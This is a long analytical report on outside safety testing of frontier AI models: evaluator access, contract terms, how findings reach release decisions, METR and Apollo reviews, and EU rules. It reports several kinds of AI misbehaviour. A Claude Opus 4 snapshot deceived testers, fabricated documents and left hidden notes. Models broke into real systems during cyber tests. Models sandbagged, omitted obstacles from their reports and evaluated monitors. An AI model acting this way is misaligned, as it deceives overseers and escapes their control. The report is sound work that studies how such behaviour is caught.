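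Google DeepMind seems to choose outside testers mainly by subject matter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight developers treated outside evaluators, using models from 2025. Google had outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Pro on autonomy, cybersecurity, societal risk, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It chose them for their expertise but did not name them. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, also without naming the testers. The institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4 or for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, so either nobody ran such tests or they were not disclosed.

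The closest thing to a shared position is a report on third-party assessment by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. The forum qualifies most of its recommendations with "may" or "where appropriate". It says developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and that outside work complements internal work but does not replace it.

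The forum describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of pathogens. Only testers who bring their own methods have much technical independence in the engineers' sense, because the others mostly work from the developer's understanding of the problem.

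The forum comes closest to setting a trigger when it suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while one near or past it "might benefit" from tests with independent methods as well. It also accepts open-ended testing of this kind by a developer's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. A company can therefore still use its own staff instead of outside testers, roughly as NIST's "and/or" allows.

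### What testers get and what they sign

Companies can give invited testers extensive access, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Outside groups examined the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack computers. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of its internal results. In biology and cybersecurity, they could test it with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. This text can reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised a test.

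Some invitations cover only a review of the company's own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it in areas such as biology and hacking. It then asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. It argued that few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. That is plausible, but the reviewers still relied on OpenAI for all the data.

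Terms differ a lot between developers. The table shows the most generous access that each of five developers reported for the model in question. The data come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison, except for Anthropic's testing time, which comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Version with fewest safeguards | Publication of results |
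|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The British institute and Apollo Research | About a week | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and both government institutes | Two to three weeks | No safety training and no filters | Needs approval, unless the tests use only the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Google's own experts rated the outputs and wrote the reports |
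| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | No safety training and no filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Not stated | No safety training and no filters | Free once the model is public |

Much of this comes from the companies' answers to a survey, and outsiders can't easily check a claim about a tester the company won't name. The figures are also weak evidence of a test's quality. xAI reported more time than OpenAI, but readers can look up who tested GPT-5 and, in METR's case, read the full report.

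Testing time may have shrunk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Testing that finishes before release can still be late. The outside tests of GPT-5 ended only after OpenAI's own staff were using the model widely, whereas xAI and Z.ai reported finishing theirs before broad internal use.

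Four of the five developers told the institute, or stated publicly, that they don't keep the evaluators' questions and the model's answers. OpenAI offered not to keep them on request, where technically feasible. This matters because a developer that could read the questions could train its next model to pass the tests.

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. In November 2025 the company published excerpts from its contracts, which define confidential information broadly. The definition covers the terms of the contract, as well as a tester's own results from any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish research based on the work. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after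 such a review. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing approval.

The clause about release dates would matter most if a developer shelved a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Any serious flaw an evaluator had found would then stay confidential unless the company agreed to publish the findings. Another excerpt is milder and ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Apollo's terms of November 2026, which thezvi quotes, protect the evaluator better because they limit the grounds for redaction.

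Most people will read about an outside test in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI shows evaluators its summary of their findings before publication so that they can check the facts, but OpenAI decides the final content. Google DeepMind kept even more editorial control over the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers chose their own methods and gave Google their data and analyses, but Google's staff decided how severe the problems were.

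OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays its testers for their time.

OpenAI revised its expectations of outside testers twice in 2026. On 28 May it published guidance on how to run trustworthy third-party evaluations. *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted evaluators to go beyond question-and-answer tests, which no longer suffice for systems such as GPT-5.5 that carry out complex, multi-step tasks. The more complex tests take longer to build and run, so the guidance makes a one-week testing window harder to defend.

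In September OpenAI named four areas for outside evaluation, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*: its safety arguments, its critical safeguards, its models' abilities in high-risk fields, and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. The work could start during training and last for weeks or months. Access would be proportionate to the question being studied, within legal, security and intellectual property limits.

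Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for this work also include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for evidence that a model deceives its users, since customers might want to know at once.

### Three levels of access

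Charnock and colleagues wanted evaluators, companies and regulators to have a common way to describe what a tester gets. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time. An evaluator with black-box access can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with the reasoning text. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further. White-box access provides full access to those calculations and more control over the training.

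From these they build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including the reasoning text, a version that never refuses, and filters on or off | Grey-box, including further training on the evaluator's data and the probabilities behind each word | White-box, including full access to the filters |
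| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in its training data, and its safeguards | Also how the developer ran its own tests, and non-public settings | Also the contents of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in abilities | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the test |

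The minimum of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice. That is four weeks, so by the figures above neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 met AL1's requirement for testing time, although OpenAI gave testers most of the versions that AL1 requires. Information was also limited. METR had OpenAI's assurance that its findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results, whereas an AL3 evaluator could read those results.

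Suppose a model can solve the problems that stop novices from growing a dangerous virus, but gives poor answers whenever a question looks like part of a test. An evaluator who can only ask questions sees a low score and can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is underperforming on purpose. The model's reasoning text may reveal this, but only if it includes the plan to underperform. At AL2 the evaluator could train the model a little on similar problems. If its score then jumped, it probably had the ability already. At AL3 the evaluator could also search the model's internal activity for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

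Black-box tests can also miss a dangerous answer by chance. If a model gives a particular short answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word can calculate how likely the answer is.

A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is even harder to find by prompting the model. A five-word trigger drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could be any of 10^20 phrases. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point to methods that use gradients, which measure how much a model's output responds to small changes in its input or internal settings. An unusually strong response to certain words can be a sign of a backdoor.

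Most of the evidence for deeper access comes from models that anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model, so its benefit there was plausible but unproven. They based their access levels on published work and discussions with experts, and did not test whether evaluators at AL2 find more than those at AL1. They still consider AL2 within reach for frontier companies.

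ITPro reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered this much narrower than the employee-like access the company had promised.

### Why developers limit access, and the replies

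Giving evaluators a version of a model that never refuses is risky because criminals would like to use it. Sharing details of the filters is also risky because they help attackers get past them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They add that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another.

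They reply that a developer can reduce most of these risks by controlling how it grants access. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through a restricted connection. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what the evaluator did, and sensitive papers can stay in a supervised reading room. Finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries with outside inspectors already use similar precautions. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but in early 2025 they thought this was not yet feasible.

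OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. Some evaluations of this kind deliberately use weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do. These incidents support strict conditions for outside testers, and OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to them for riskier work. But they don't justify keeping the tests in-house, because an unreleased model had also reached external systems during OpenAI's own cyber testing, as eWeek reports.

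Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, since an evaluator can't forget what they have read. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and wants developers to protect their training data and the model itself. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests if a company can't safely share the techniques behind them. This is a real constraint, but the Forum's phrase doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, the evaluator may never learn that a relevant document exists.

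Sealed computing environments could eventually let evaluators run tests on data without seeing or copying all of it. Charnock and colleagues concede that these tools must become more efficient and less cumbersome before companies can rely on them at scale. Until then, they suggest, a company worried about disclosing technical details could give evaluators deeper access to the model instead. They acknowledge that this only partly works. For example, some backdoors are very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the whole training dataset, and deep access is of little use to an evaluator without time to use it.

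Staff time is a more ordinary limit, since someone at the company has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate it and using standard terms, such as those in AEF-1, to shorten the negotiations. They also argue that since companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. This argument is weak because a company that volunteers for a week of limited testing may not gain from a month of deep testing, and may value the public credibility of an outside test more than the findings.

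Longer tests can also delay a launch, and the model may change during testing. An evaluator who starts four weeks before release could test a model quite different from the one customers receive. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and the final launch candidates. With access to both, an evaluator can build the tests on an early version and rerun them on the final one if it arrives early enough.

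## How outside reports reach those who decide on a release, 2025 to 2026

An evaluator with plenty of time, deep access and the final model can still have no influence on a release if the people who decide on it read the report too late or not at all. Developers publish little about how reports reach these people. One of the clearest public records concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025 after Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version.

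### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early snapshot of the model, a version saved before training had finished. Anthropic writes in the model's system card that it wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo put the snapshot in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal, and watched what it did.

The snapshot deceived people more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. It sometimes stuck to a lie when testers asked follow-up questions. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for later versions of itself or tried to write self-spreading worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

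Anthropic's staff had largely seen the same behaviour themselves, and they called the increase over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning. They blamed most of it on the snapshot obeying harmful instructions too readily, a fault they hadn't yet fixed. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used the ordinary instruction to be a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic added that artificial details, such as a firm named SocialMedia Co., made the absolute level of risk hard to judge.

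The company then released a later version without any results from Apollo's tests on it. It relied on similar scenarios of its own, some of which it ran with an automated auditing tool that produced 414 transcripts of the final version. It concluded that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use.

A commenter in *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received that advice and did not hire it again to test the final model. The commenter thought other companies were far worse, because they neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions. That comparison is fair to Anthropic, which published the advice in its own system card. But a fix that works in a company's own scenarios may fail in someone else's, and Apollo already had the tests, so repeating them would probably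 have taken little work.

Apollo's report arrived before the launch, and Anthropic changed the model. Anthropic's staff already knew about the fault, so an outsider can't tell how much Apollo's advice contributed to the change. Anthropic didn't respond to the advice about internal use. Elsewhere in the system card, it mentions reviewing internal and external pilot use of the model but doesn't say which snapshot was used.

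### Who receives the findings

Anthropic's account of the episode leaves out who in the company read Apollo's report. The omission matters because a safety researcher can retrain a model but usually can't stop its launch.

At OpenAI, findings can pass through the internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee governs safety practices across OpenAI, according to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Paul Christiano, who sits on the committee, headed safety at the American government's testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and now leads the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. At least one member can therefore read an evaluation critically, provided the committee gets the evaluator's own report and not just a staff summary.

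Some outside work reaches the people who decide on a release only after the company has combined it with its own. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to test their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that never refuses. The specialists scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used the scores in its overall assessment for deployment. An executive who sees only that assessment may not learn that one specialist was much more worried than the rest.

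Anthropic's outside reviewers receive a risk report only after executives have approved it, so the directors may hear the company's case well before any outside objections. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a review of the misalignment section by Claude, but a review by the company's own model can't count as independent.

### Four powers a report can have

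Getting a report to the right person is not enough if that person can ignore it. An outside report could have any of four powers over a release:

| Power | What it means for the developer | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The developer can read the report and do as it likes | Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4 |
| Advice that must be answered | The developer must follow each recommendation or explain why not | OpenAI's response to the reviewers of gpt-oss, which it gave voluntarily |
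| A condition | The developer can't release the model until a stated step is complete | Anthropic's promise of a full external review in some cases, though a release need not wait for it |
| A veto | The developer can't release the model without the evaluator's consent | None in Anthropic's scaling policy or OpenAI's frameworks |

Developers have mostly given outside assessors only the power to inform their decisions. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to make recommendations that can "meaningfully inform" a developer's decisions, which leaves the decisions with the developer.

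OpenAI publicly answered the gpt-oss reviewers. METR, one of the reviewers, separately published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can compare the two accounts. OpenAI hopes to use this kind of review elsewhere, but that doesn't commit it to answering every evaluator.

A veto would most directly address the developer's conflict of interest, because a company that stood to earn from a launch could no longer overrule the tester. But the tester would need a good basis for blocking a release. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, doubts that the field has one yet (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She argues that companies don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores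 on a company's tests may only mean that the model learned to do well on them. She therefore thinks that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, and wants companies to make the evidence about risk public.

Her argument is stronger against vetoes than against the weaker powers. A company can answer advice in writing even when the science is unsettled, and it can let an evaluator repeat its tests on the final model. For Claude Opus 4, a veto on the early snapshot might have changed little, because Anthropic was going to replace that version anyway. A requirement that Apollo test the final model would have filled the gap in the evidence.

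### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's published reviews of four Anthropic documents are the longest public record of one evaluator checking one company's arguments. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models. The reviews resemble what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, in which outsiders check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. The forum warns that documents describe how safeguards should work, and that reviewers who don't test anything themselves may miss how those safeguards fail in practice.

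In its first such document, a pilot report from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR saw drafts with and without the redactions, so it could judge what the public would miss. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Customers were already using both models when the review came out in October, but the review could still matter for later releases because Anthropic meant the argument to cover some future models too.

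The next review concerned the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the company's report, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one. METR found the evidence in the March version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. The model stayed on sale during the review and the accompanying change to the published argument.

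METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

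METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the launch, when people were already using the model. This included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

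Anthropic planned to revise its Risk Report, and METR wrote a second review that anticipated the changes. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. METR's criticism may have contributed to that update, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

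METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions after hearing from the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

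The other part, on automated research, had higher stakes. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its work enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development. In August Anthropic did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to check. METR had 11 weeks with internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. Its best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

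METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as saying it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed it.

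This disagreement matters because the threshold closely matches one of the tests for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's scaling policy, so crossing it could help to trigger a full external review. But Anthropic judges whether the threshold has been crossed, and METR's doubts alone do not oblige it to act. Those doubts also became public nearly four months after 15 July.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern if faster AI progress is itself the danger. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and print a table of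 the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's judgement in choosing between them.

The October review was published in full, even though METR had a weaker right to publish then than in November. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only a report, while the November team had seen the data behind one. Evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a company wants to keep secret, so their public reports can be less complete.

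An outside review can also have effects before the reviewers write anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff preparing transcripts for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. METR's review helped expose the fourth incident because Anthropic had to collect records for it, an effect that would not appear in a list of METR's recommendations.

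### The Frontier Risk Report and GPT-5.6 Sol

In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it study their most capable internal models, including the text of the models' reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used the models. METR wrote a private report for each company and, in May, published one on the industry as a whole.

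The companies had no right to approve the industry report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which the evaluators had to submit some reports for approval. However, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to METR's announcement, which backlist reproduces in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

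METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a term its *Progress Report* (2026) uses for a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. The finding concerned models that companies were already using internally, so a condition or veto that applied only to public releases would not have covered that use. METR wants outsiders to assess internal use periodically throughout the industry.

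The private reports could still have led a company to tighten its monitoring, but outsiders would learn of that only if the company or METR disclosed it. The effects of work on a specific weakness are easier to trace. In a separate project initiated by an Anthropic employee, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An engineer can fix such vulnerabilities without waiting for the board to decide how much risk to accept.

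METR also continued to test individual models before launch. On 26 June 2026 it published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Updates* describes the evaluation as independent and "predeployment". Results from testing before a launch can influence it, but judging whether these did would require knowing when OpenAI's executives received them and what they had planned to do before that.

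### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

An outside report's publication date can be misleading about when the testing took place. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on the model's unauthorised attacks in simulation on 28 September, but it had tested a pre-release version.

The two dates don't establish whether OpenAI had these findings by 3 September, or which executives had seen them. OpenAI had announced that government agencies would test the model, and an institute can brief a developer privately long before it publishes. If OpenAI had the findings by then, its leaders decided that their safeguards were good enough; otherwise, the findings came too late to affect the start of the rollout. Developers and evaluators could settle such questions by publishing the date on which the developer received the findings.

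GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearer example of test results stopping a launch, but OpenAI's own tests exposed the model's deception and overreach. Outsiders may still have contributed. If the institute had already told OpenAI about unauthorised attacks by the earlier model, the company's testers had good reason to look for similar behaviour in the new one. Outside evaluators may also have tested GPT-6.1 Astra and found the same faults, but their findings might not be public because OpenAI's published contract terms treat results from an unreleased model as confidential.

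The public usually learns that a test changed a decision only if the company reports it, and companies have reasons to report some cases and not others. In a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed a delay among the costly steps his company had taken for safety. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. A company gains some credit by announcing a delay like this, but little by saying that an outsider had to point out the danger, and even less by admitting that it ignored a warning. Published cases therefore can't show how often outside findings matter, or even whether the true figure is higher or lower than those cases suggest.

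OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to highlights of OpenAI's system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. These comparisons are all with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that had made it shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

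## The European Union's rules on external evaluation, 2022 to 2026

Under European law, companies no longer make some of these choices themselves. In 2022, the EU wrote detailed independence rules for auditors of large online platforms. Its later rules for the most capable AI models are vaguer about who may do the testing, but they call for outside tests before a model goes on sale, whereas platform auditors examine services that people already use.

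### Auditors of platforms and certifiers of AI products

The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of themselves at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risk that its service spreads illegal content.

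Article 37 restricts who may do the audit. A firm can't take the job if it sold the platform or a connected company, such as its parent, other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell them any for 12 months after the audit. It can't audit the platform or connected companies for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result.

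The European ban on consulting, unlike the American one in Sarbanes-Oxley, continues for a year after the audit, which makes it harder for a platform to reward a lenient audit with a consulting contract. The ten-year limit on audits is generous, but when it is reached the platform must replace the whole audit firm, not just the partners in charge. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial.

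If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the platform must, within one month, explain how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report and its response, without the confidential parts. Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly lacked the power to require a response.

The AI Act of 2024 sets separate rules for "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the system's developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't help design or market high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that might conflict with its independence. Where the Act requires a certificate, the developer can't sell the system without one. Notified bodies don't certify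 general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators. One of the Act's explanatory recitals allows "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, which seems to leave the choice to the company.

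The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. The chairs who led work on its *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

Under Appendix 3.5 of that chapter, a signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model "in addition to internal model evaluations", unless one of two exemptions applies. The outsiders must run evaluations themselves. A review of the company's own results, like the one OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, doesn't seem to be enough.

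The duty applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company may need several evaluators, because a group that tests hacking skills well may know little about biological weapons.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called directly for independent experts to test models before deployment. The final text achieves a similar result indirectly. Outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market, though Appendix 3.5 doesn't set a date for it. The final text also adds exemptions.

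Because the duty is tied to placing a model on the market, outside evaluators may become involved late. A company that uses a new model only for its own research generally hasn't placed it on the market. During such internal use, the Code requires lighter tests at points the company chooses, and these don't have to involve outsiders. METR's finding about rogue deployments concerned models at this stage.

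### Who counts as qualified and independent

To qualify under the Code, an evaluator must know the risk in question well, have skill and experience in testing models, and have suitable information security. If it needs confidential commercial information, it must also agree to protect it.

The Code's glossary defines an independent evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. Contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies are meant to protect that freedom.

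This definition covers much of what IEEE 1012 calls managerial and financial independence, but it is less exact than the platform rules:

| | Platform auditor under the Digital Services Act | Outside evaluator under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The platform pays, and the fee can't depend on the result | No rule on who pays, but no financial dependence |
| Other work for the company | None on the audited matters for 12 months before and after | No set period |
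| Length of the relationship | At most ten consecutive years | No set limit |
| Control over the findings | The platform must not unduly influence the audit | The evaluator must be free from the developer's control |

"Dependence" is the hardest word to apply. An organisation that earns 2 per cent of its income from a developer is hardly dependent on it, and one that earns 80 per cent clearly is, but the Code sets no threshold. An evaluator whose fee rises with a favourable result would presumably not meet the definition, though the Code doesn't explicitly ban such fees. The definition also covers present ties better than future ones, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer next year may not depend on the company today.

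### What evaluators receive, and who reads their findings

Signatories to the Code must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal calculations, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code can therefore require more than the black-box access most outsiders have had. Evaluators can also receive relevant training data and earlier test results. A company may run background checks on people who could access an unreleased model's files.

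The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, so a company could argue that a particular test needs less. But it would struggle to defend one week for a new method on a new model.

Under the Code, developers also can't store or analyse evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. But the Code doesn't set a deadline after which evaluators who test a model before release may publish, so when they can publish largely depends on their contracts.

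Outside evaluators have more rights under the rules if they study a model after it goes on sale. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These evaluators can therefore publish unfavorable findings, but only after customers have started using the model.

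Before release, the signatory sends a Model Report to its main outside reader, the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and whether and how the outside evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model. The company must include the evaluators' own reports if they are available, as far as confidentiality agreements and the evaluators' control over publication allow.

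The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can delay it by up to 15 business days if it sends a shorter interim report. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding but need not include the outside evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may read the company's account of an evaluation up to three weeks before it sees what the evaluators wrote.

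The Code creates a clearer reporting line for assurance inside the company. Assurance means checking whether the company manages risk adequately, and Measure 8.1 distinguishes it from overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, and supporting and monitoring that work. The executive in charge of monitoring can't also run research or product development. The assurance provider reports to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. The company must have internal assurance, and external assurance "as appropriate".

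An outside firm hired for assurance would therefore report to a level above the executives responsible for the launch. An evaluator who tests the model under Appendix 3.5 has no right to do so, and the company could send the findings to a safety team alone. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure's wording most needs clarifying, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The Commission published the document on 28 October, more than a year after the Code.

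### The two exemptions

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with the AI Office having received its report, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

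The company then compares the two models and must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on benchmarks of both general ability and abilities relevant to that risk. The company may disregard minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk. It must also know of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could be expected to make the new model materially more dangerous.

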